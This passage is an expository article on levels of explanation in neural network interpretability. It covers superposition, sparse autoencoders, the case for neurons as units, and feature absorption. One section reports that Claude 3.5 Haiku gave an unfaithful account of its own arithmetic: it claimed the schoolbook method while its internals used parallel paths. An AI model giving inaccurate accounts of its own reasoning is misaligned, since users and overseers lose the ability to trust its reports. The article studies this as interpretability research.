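# Levels of abstraction in explanations of neural network internals

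## What it means to explain a network at a level

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers write the code that combines these numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them until the program does well on a large body of examples. Nobody picks the weights by hand, so nobody knows beforehand what procedure the trained network will follow. The field of interpretability tries to find out, and its mechanistic branch does so by examining the network's internal computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that branch, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define its task as characterising how a model computes its output, at different levels of granularity.

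Researchers can describe the same network as billions of weights, as neurons, as learned features, as circuits, as an algorithm over a few named variables, or in sentences about what it represents. These descriptions can all be true at once, but each leaves out different things, so they are useful for different questions and can be wrong in different ways.

### Inside a transformer

The network is usually a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants. It takes in text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. For each identifier, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers (often thousands of them) learned during training.

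From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the stream: the output of its attention module and the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If h₀ is the starting vector at some position, and A and M stand for the two outputs, then after three layers the stream there holds

h₃ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + (A₃ + M₃)

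The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales vectors. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what each component contributed.

An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mix of their information. This is how the vector for "bat" can lose its animal sense when "baseball" came earlier in the text. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (in the original design, one that turns negative values into zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

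An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer and position for a given input. Unlike the weights, it changes from one input to the next. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and researchers mostly look for meaning in the directions of that space.

### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several properties with no apparent connection, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have therefore turned from neurons to features as units of explanation. A feature is a property that the network represents, and researchers usually identify it with a direction in activation space. The leading explanation for why these directions do not line up with individual neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A common tool for finding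 the directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things that people call a "feature". The vehicle is the part of the network's internals that carries information, such as a direction. The content is what the information is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher who finds a real direction but gives it the wrong label is mistaken only about the content.

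A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components or features that carries out a particular behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to push the output towards "Austin". A shortcut that skips the Texas step runs in parallel with this path.

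A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from activations, for instance whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Probing only observes. An intervention changes an internal state so that the researcher can see what difference it makes, and it comes in three main kinds:

- Ablation removes something. Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its second line normally ended in "rabbit"; in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers subtracted the "rabbit" part of the internal state and the line ended in "habit".
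- Steering adds a direction. At the same point in the couplet the researchers injected "green", and the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.
- Patching copies in a state from another run. Lindsey and colleagues found California features on a prompt about Oakland, put them in place of the Texas features on the Dallas prompt, and got "Sacramento".

The boundaries are not strict in practice. When Lindsey and colleagues "inhibit" a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is a stronger intervention than removing it.

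### Marr's three levels

Most talk of levels goes back to the vision neuroscientist David Marr. He held that understanding an information-processing device requires asking what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what physical medium it runs in. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the scheme with a calculator that works out 89 + 12 = 101.

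At the computational level, the calculator adds, and an explanation at this level includes why it adds. Marr's own example was a cash register. As *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) retells it, shoppers expect the order of the goods at the till to make no difference to the bill. Such expectations correspond to the rules of arithmetic, which is why the machine should add rather than, say, multiply. At the algorithmic level, the calculator might work on decimal digits from right to left, carrying when a column exceeds nine, or it might work in binary, where the same sum is 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. At the implementation level, the calculator is made of silicon circuits, though gears would also work.

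Each level of explanation suits different questions. A calculator gives the same answer for 12 + 89 and 89 + 12 because order doesn't matter in addition, and studying the chip won't make this clearer. The algorithm explains why longer numbers take more steps, and the hardware explains why the display goes blank in the cold.

There need not be exactly three levels. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), listed four, with "mechanisms" such as adders and memories between the algorithm and the basic components. The general idea behind any such list matters more than the number of levels.

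### Replacing many variables with few

In that paper, Marr drew a comparison with heat, noting that nobody describes thermodynamic effects with a separate wave equation for every particle. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each with its own velocity. Temperature replaces those velocities with one number, proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules' motion. In general, a higher level comes with a function that maps each detailed state to a value of a coarser variable, and many detailed states share a value. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) describes the usual method as clustering "micro-variables" into a "macro-variable". In the Dallas example, the U.S. state is such a variable, and its value, Texas or California, stands in for the activity of a group of features.

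A higher-level explanation deliberately leaves out detail, which is harmless unless that detail matters to the question being asked. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the example of a heater that could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest to show that a useful abstraction often ignores rare low-level states. The thermostat setting would tell the occupants very little about that room. Similarly, a summary of a network may hold on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones, so it should come with a statement of where it applies.

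There is also reason to doubt the whole comparison with gases. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by everything since birth. This passage is about brains, but the weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either. Averaging works for a gas because it hardly matters which molecule is which. In a network, researchers have to discover which groupings matter, and tidy ones may not exist.

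### The levels in use for networks

The sum 36 + 59 is a good example because Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes it. Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the rough size, using a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and gives a sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, and gives a sum that ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95. The table shows what a description at each level would contain, and its last column gives a simplified description of this sum at each level.

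| Level | What the description consists of | Question it can answer | Applied to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every parameter, with the code that combines them | What exactly will the output be? | The full arithmetic that ends in "95" |
| Neurons | Single hidden units and the inputs that activate them | Does any one unit track this property? | A list of the units active on the prompt |
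| Features | Directions that stand for properties | What information is present here? | "Near 92"; "ends in 5" |
| Circuit | Features or components and the connections between them | Which parts produce the behaviour, through which steps? | The two paths and the place where they join |
| High-level model | A few named variables and a rule | What would change if an intermediate value changed? | Take an estimate and a last digit; output the nearest number that fits both |
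| Sentences | Claims in words about what the network represents or does | What does the network take into account? | "It works out the size and the last digit separately" |

This list is incomplete. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add the geometry of activity across many units and the path that activity takes over time. The list is also not a strict hierarchy, since a sentence can be about a neuron as easily as about an algorithm.

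A description can also omit information that its level should provide. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticize many studies for treating a component's causal effect as the explanation without specifying the operation the component performs. In their example, factual recall, researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but it turned out that intervening on those layers is not necessarily an effective way to edit the fact.

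### Where Marr's scheme fits badly

Applied literally to a language model, Marr's scheme omits the procedure that the network learned, and so suggests that there is nothing left to explain. Keller and Eisenmann go through the levels: engineers understand the logic gates in the hardware, the software specifies a series of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the training objective themselves. None of this would lead anyone to the two paths the network uses to add 36 and 59. The code runs the learned procedure but does not contain it in any readable form.

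So "algorithm" has to cover descriptions at several degrees of detail. The matrix multiplications, the lookup from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5", and "estimate, then fix the last digit" are all procedures, and all correctly describe the same event. Authors also assign the same work to different levels. Ku and colleagues put circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level because they regard artificial neurons as the medium, whereas Keller and Eisenmann regard computer hardware as the medium. Vilas and colleagues distinguish the degree of detail from Marr's levels, and note that explanations at the implementation level alone can describe neurons, circuits or whole modules. Readers therefore learn little from the label "algorithmic" until the author names the units.

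The top level is also less settled than it looks. A manufacturer decides that a calculator adds, but researchers have to find out what a network computes. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the right answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. This gap would be strange in a device that simply counts, but it makes sense in one that predicts likely text, since 30 presumably appears more often in writing than 29. A top-level account can be useful even if it is only approximately true. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic system may explain a network's behavior even if the mechanism inside is not symbolic. For example, saying that a network approximates addition explains why its answers are right without settling whether anything inside it corresponds to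 a carry.

The connections between Marr's levels are too useful to neglect when explaining networks, though Marr himself considered the levels only loosely related. Knowing the task narrows the search for algorithms, and knowing the implementation rules some of them out. For example, a transformer with forty layers cannot perform a thousand dependent steps before producing its next token. Vilas and colleagues give a case from neuroscience, where researchers had long known which brain circuits take part in speech processing but understood the parts better only once they had a hypothesis about the computational steps.

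### Why the choice of level matters

Lillicrap and Kording observe that researchers have a complete description of a trained network at the lowest level, including every weight and elementary operation, but still can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. They think this description is too long to understand. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. They argue that if a network's skill depends on many irregular facts about the world, no short description of it will work, and researchers would do better to study how networks learn.

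This is a strong argument against a compact account of a whole network, but a much weaker one against a compact account of a single behaviour, such as the Dallas circuit. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) takes a middle position, that some description shorter than a list of all weights and activities should exist but may not satisfy anyone. The experience of Lindsey and colleagues supports this. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

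A short description of a network can be clear but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match the internal computation. After Claude 3.5 Haiku had answered 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got there. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, but their analysis of the same prompt showed two parallel paths instead. The reply describes a correct way to add, but it is false as an account of what the network did, and a reader couldn't tell this from the wording. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately.

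No single level suits every purpose. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition, and they expect someone who wants to control outputs to need different parts from someone who wants to detect deception. Hu and colleagues worry that researchers assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method produced a result. They would treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis that evidence from neighbouring levels can count against. The two positions seem compatible, because researchers can choose a question to suit their purpose, but whether studying neurons, for example, can answer it is a matter of fact.

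The work then has a natural order: choose the units, build a description from them, test it against the network, and choose among the descriptions that pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides current practice into finding the part of the network responsible for a behaviour and then giving its components a human-readable explanation. That division covers only the second step, building a description. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go through the steps more than once. A failed test may mean that the description or the units were wrong, and the test alone will not always show which.

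## Choosing the basic unit: neurons or learned features

The neuron is the natural first choice of unit because it is already part of the network and produces a single number that a researcher can record over many inputs. In early work on image models, researchers gathered the pictures that activated a neuron most strongly, described what the pictures had in common, and then studied the weights connecting the neurons they had described. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) hoped to find meaningful algorithms in those weights.

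Much of this work used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Its early layers contain neurons with obvious descriptions, such as curve detectors, but neurons in the deeper layers were harder to describe. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of polysemanticity. Such a neuron is a poor basic unit of explanation because, if it feeds a later neuron, nobody can tell from the connection alone whether cats or cars matter there.

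Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. By then many researchers had given up on single neurons and had a theory of why they were so messy.

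### Superposition

A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. As a result, activating one feature looks like slightly activating several others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a small network noisily simulating a larger one. The noise does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

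To see whether training would produce such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n artificial features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

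The smallest case has two equally important features, A and B, and one dimension. The network could use the dimension for A and ignore B, or it could store A as positive numbers and B as negative ones, so that h = A − B. ReLU(h) then recovers A and ReLU(−h) recovers B, exactly unless A and B occur together. (If A is 0.8 and B is 0.3, the network returns 0.5 and 0.) Write p for the chance that a feature is present. Sharing the dimension gives a mean squared error of p²/3, since an error requires both features at once. Using the dimension only for A and always guessing B's mean gives p/3 − p²/4. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below 4/7, and if each feature is present 1% of the time, its error is about a hundredth as large.

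The trained networks behaved accordingly. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the data became sparser, the networks stored extra features, first in opposite pairs like A and B, then in more complicated geometric arrangements. Networks without the ReLU never stored extra features, however sparse the data.

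So superposition can happen, and sometimes it is the best a network can do. That doesn't show it explains the cat-and-car neuron, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, because superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines it, depends on the number of features. A layer with two neurons and two features has no superposition, but both neurons will respond to both features if the features lie along the diagonals.

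### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features outnumber neurons, researchers need some way to find the directions, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) became the usual method. A researcher runs the model on a large amount of text and saves the activation x at one layer for every token. The SAE then learns to rebuild these activations in two steps.

The encoder turns x into a much longer list f:

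f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token. Their dictionaries were eight times as wide, so f had 32,768 entries. The encoder measures how well x matches each row of W_enc, b_enc sets a threshold, and ReLU turns every match below the threshold into zero.

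The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Column i of W_dec is the direction for feature i. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in f and adds the results.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. It isn't enough on its own, because 32,768 directions can rebuild 4,096 numbers in endless ways, most of which use thousands of meaningless active entries. The sparsity penalty on the right grows with the size of each active entry, so the loss is lowest when each direction explains a lot about the inputs where it occurs. If an activation consists of 3 units of a "Texas" direction, 2 units of a "capital" direction and a small remainder, the ideal f has two nonzero entries, and the loss is the squared length of the remainder plus 5λ. The researcher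 chooses λ. When it is small, the reconstruction is accurate but too many features are active. Increasing it makes the features cleaner but eventually makes the reconstruction poor. Training also has to hold the decoder's columns to a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and stretching the columns to compensate.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a numbered list of directions without names. To label a feature, a language model is given the passages on which it is most active, with the activation marked at each token, and writes a short description. To check the description, another model uses it alone to predict the activations on new passages, and is scored on how closely its predictions follow the real values. The OpenAI project of 2023 used this procedure on neurons, and it works unchanged on SAE features because both give one number per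 token. It also has the same limitations for both. The passages that activate a unit most strongly may not be typical of those that activate it weakly, and a description of what activates a unit doesn't explain what the unit then contributes to the output.

SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a model performs worse when it runs on the reconstructions, a problem that can't be seen from the feature labels. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which can reduce performance further. Arora and colleagues list other drawbacks: the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct has no interpretation, features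 can split into narrower ones, and anyone who wants to follow a model through training has to train dictionaries along the way.

### The case for returning to neurons

Some of the evidence against neurons came from comparisons with SAEs that measured the wrong part of the MLP. Arora and colleagues point out that these earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after its second matrix, where the values are no longer neuron activations. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons, but nothing similar favors the individual coordinates of the output.

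Arora and colleagues compared the options on subject-verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers ranked the units by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the top ones, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained. Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. At first, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. With a better method of estimating influence, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference. The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment of Lindsey and colleagues on a Llama model. They found small sets of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

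Agreement in short template sentences is an easy test case, and this result alone would not overturn a decade of evidence for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata goes much further in his essay, arguing that the field misread its classic examples, including some he helped publish.

One was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they took this for superposition, in which the network was storing the car as a combination that later neurons could read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post …* (newsroomamerica.com, 2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. That reading is easy to test, since the neuron should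 also respond to V shapes on other objects. Without such a test, the argument is weak, because almost any two sets of pictures share some shape.

Cammarata's retraining experiment is better evidence. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and the training data but added standard, more recent architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, neurons in the small versions should have responded to many unrelated concepts. Instead, they covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This counts against superposition as the reason InceptionV1's neurons were hard to interpret,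 though Cammarata himself judged which neurons were "easily interpretable".

For language models his main figure concerns "poles", a term that requires a look at how current MLPs work. Many of them use a gated design, in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU whose output is close to zero when its input is strongly negative. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron has much effect, and the other reading can make the activation positive or negative. The MLP multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream, so a negative activation subtracts the vector. The neuron's two poles, positive and negative, can have different meanings.

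In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

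He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then extends to related patterns, which lead to others in turn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated triggers. Knowing how the neuron developed explains why they share it, and gives researchers some hope of finding a connection where none is visible.

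But knowing the history doesn't shorten the description much, because anyone predicting when the neuron will fire still has to know about both "iy" and "do it yourself". Whether we say the neuron has one job or two is partly a choice of words, and the 90% figure depends on that choice. Comparing that figure with the 1.7% from 2023 also doesn't measure progress, because the models, tools and criteria have all changed.

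### Testing the descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, November 2026), replaces some of these judgements with measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A shared expert also runs on every token.

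They first tested how many activations matter by removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass. The model's loss, the usual measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This makes neurons easier to label, since a description that fits only the strong activations may cover most of what a neuron contributes.

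Next they studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes". A neuron with two modes has two functions, whatever its top passages look like. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model that saw the description had to pass several tests:

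- It could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95% accuracy.
- It could predict the strong activations token by token. When the researchers ablated a neuron and put the predicted values in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that was possible to restore.
- It could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

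The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. A description that just said "American places" would probably separate the Colorado neuron's passages from random ones without identifying what the neuron is for. The simulation test is more demanding because it measures whether the description is good enough for the network's later layers. However, it covers only the high-activation range, and the 73% is a share of a ceiling, not of all the damage. Writing text that sets a new activation record shows that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, but the neuron could have a second trigger that the text doesn't contain.

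With enough text and a capable enough language model, it may be possible to find a plausible description for almost any direction in activation space. Tigges and colleagues therefore include baselines that use random directions in place of neurons. If random mixtures of neurons can be described just as well, good descriptions are evidence that the language model is good at describing, not that neurons are natural units. The evidence for neurons is the margin by which they beat these mixtures.

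*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides independent support by examining what neurons contribute to a model's output, rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the output towards "John", so its effect is consistent even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

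This partly explains why neurons looked so bad in 2023, when researchers judged them mostly by the texts that activated them. The inputs are still no simpler, however, so anyone who uses the "John" neuron to detect hacking will get false alarms on text from the Gospels.

### Objections and replies

Cammarata's essay drew both enthusiasm and sharp criticism. According to newsroomamerica.com, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update on the state of the field. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, replied that some readers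 had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Potts made his remark before the companion paper appeared, and the paper answers part of it because the sparsity and simulation results are measurements rather than hunches. Hilton's objection still stands. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labelling the parts is different from understanding how they work together.

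The most detailed objection concerns scale. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found the share of neurons that must stay active on each token to keep loss from rising more than the same 2.9%. This share falls as models grow in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts). In Google's Gemma 3, it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number that must stay active rises about twentyfold.

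| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even for the model that Goodfire tested, the figure of 7.8% of activations remaining excludes the shared expert. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert unchanged. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the proportion of active neurons kept was about 18%. Ranking all of these neurons together reduced it to 12%.

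The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. It next plans a labelling study of the 90% claim.

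These numbers don't contradict the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, because the two studies measured different things. Making one verb agree with its subject is a single decision, which 200 neurons can account for. Predicting the next token almost as well as the full model, on any text, draws on everything the model has learned that is relevant to that text. An explanation of one behaviour may therefore stay short as models grow, while a full account of what happens at one token gets longer. This fits Hilton's pessimism about whole models and still leaves neurons usable for narrower questions.

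Another doubt is about which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on. testingthewaters (2026) raises it in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, arguing that interpretability has to work on unfamiliar inputs if it is to warn anyone of unexpected behaviour. The post suggests testing on gibberish, patterns that the model must learn within the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The request is reasonable, because a description based on a neuron's strongest activations in ordinary text has not been tested on inputs designed to produce strange activations.

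Image models also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components captured the network's function more completely and were easier to interpret. Cammarata, who blames old architectures for messy neurons, could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1. The result still shows that neurons are not good units in every network, so researchers need to check each new architecture separately.

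### Splitting the weights instead

Neurons and SAE features are both ways of dividing up activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes to one direction:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Piece i measures how much of vᵢ is present in its input and adds that much of uᵢ to its output. A matrix has infinitely many such splits. Training optimizes for one in which the network needs only a few pieces for each input, so that removing the rest barely changes its output. Splitting by neuron is a special case, in which each piece of the MLP's second matrix consists of a neuron's output vector and that neuron's position in the list. Parameter decomposition uses the data to determine whether another split is better.

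If MLP neurons were in superposition, with many overlapping computations packed into them, a good decomposition should find more pieces in use than there are neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that a recent method called VPD finds fewer. She takes this as one reason to think that superposition, or something like it, occurs in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Her other reasons are that overlap everywhere would produce too much noise, that correcting the noise would probably not be worth it, and that compression is much more necessary in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) add their outputs to a stream of only 4,096 dimensions.

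Her argument depends on how well the decomposition works, because a method that misses pieces would also give too low a count. But if she is right, the two sides of the debate have mostly been describing different parts of the network.

### What speaks for each unit

In the MLPs of current language models, neurons now look like a better starting point than learned features. Using neurons requires no additional training and introduces no reconstruction error. Versions of a model are also easy to compare, because finetuning changes the neurons' weights but doesn't renumber them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a finetuned model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the finetuning had hidden. Steering with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering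 methods. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The residual stream has no neurons, and its individual coordinates have no special status. To learn what information is present between layers, a researcher therefore has to find meaningful directions, and an SAE can do this without a list of concepts chosen in advance. SAEs are also the natural choice for a concept that many neurons represent together but no single neuron represents. Their drawbacks are reconstruction error and dependence on how they were trained, so two dictionaries for the same layer can break the same activations into different features.

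Parameter decomposition suits questions about mechanisms, such as which part of the weights stores a fact or performs a step, and it applies to attention as well as to MLPs. It needs its own compute-intensive training run, and researchers have much less experience with it than with SAEs. When two kinds of unit could both work, the agreement experiment is a practical way to choose between them. It involves building a circuit from each for the same behaviour and comparing how many units each circuit needs to preserve that behaviour when everything else is set to its average.

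## How fine-grained a feature should be

A network's architecture fixes how many neurons it has, but the researcher chooses how many features an SAE can learn, and that choice changes what the SAE finds. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation where a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Both can reconstruct the activations reasonably well, and the training loss doesn't show which distinctions the model itself uses.

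*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls the dictionary's entries "latents" and reserves "feature" for properties the model represents. The distinction is useful here because the question is how well the latents match the features.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an early example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with "l" and another for tokens that start with "L", and anyone interested in both cases can use both latents.

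Absorption is harder to notice. One of Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The direction of the "short" latent contains only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent before ablating it, the effect was no longer significant. The model was still using the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had put that information in the "short" latent instead of the general one.

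Someone labelling the main latent from its strongest examples would write "starts with S" and see nothing wrong. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for an S-word such as "sun" is s, and the activation for "short" is s + t. Here are two ways for a pair of latents to handle them:

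| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | reads s, writes s | reads s − t, writes s |
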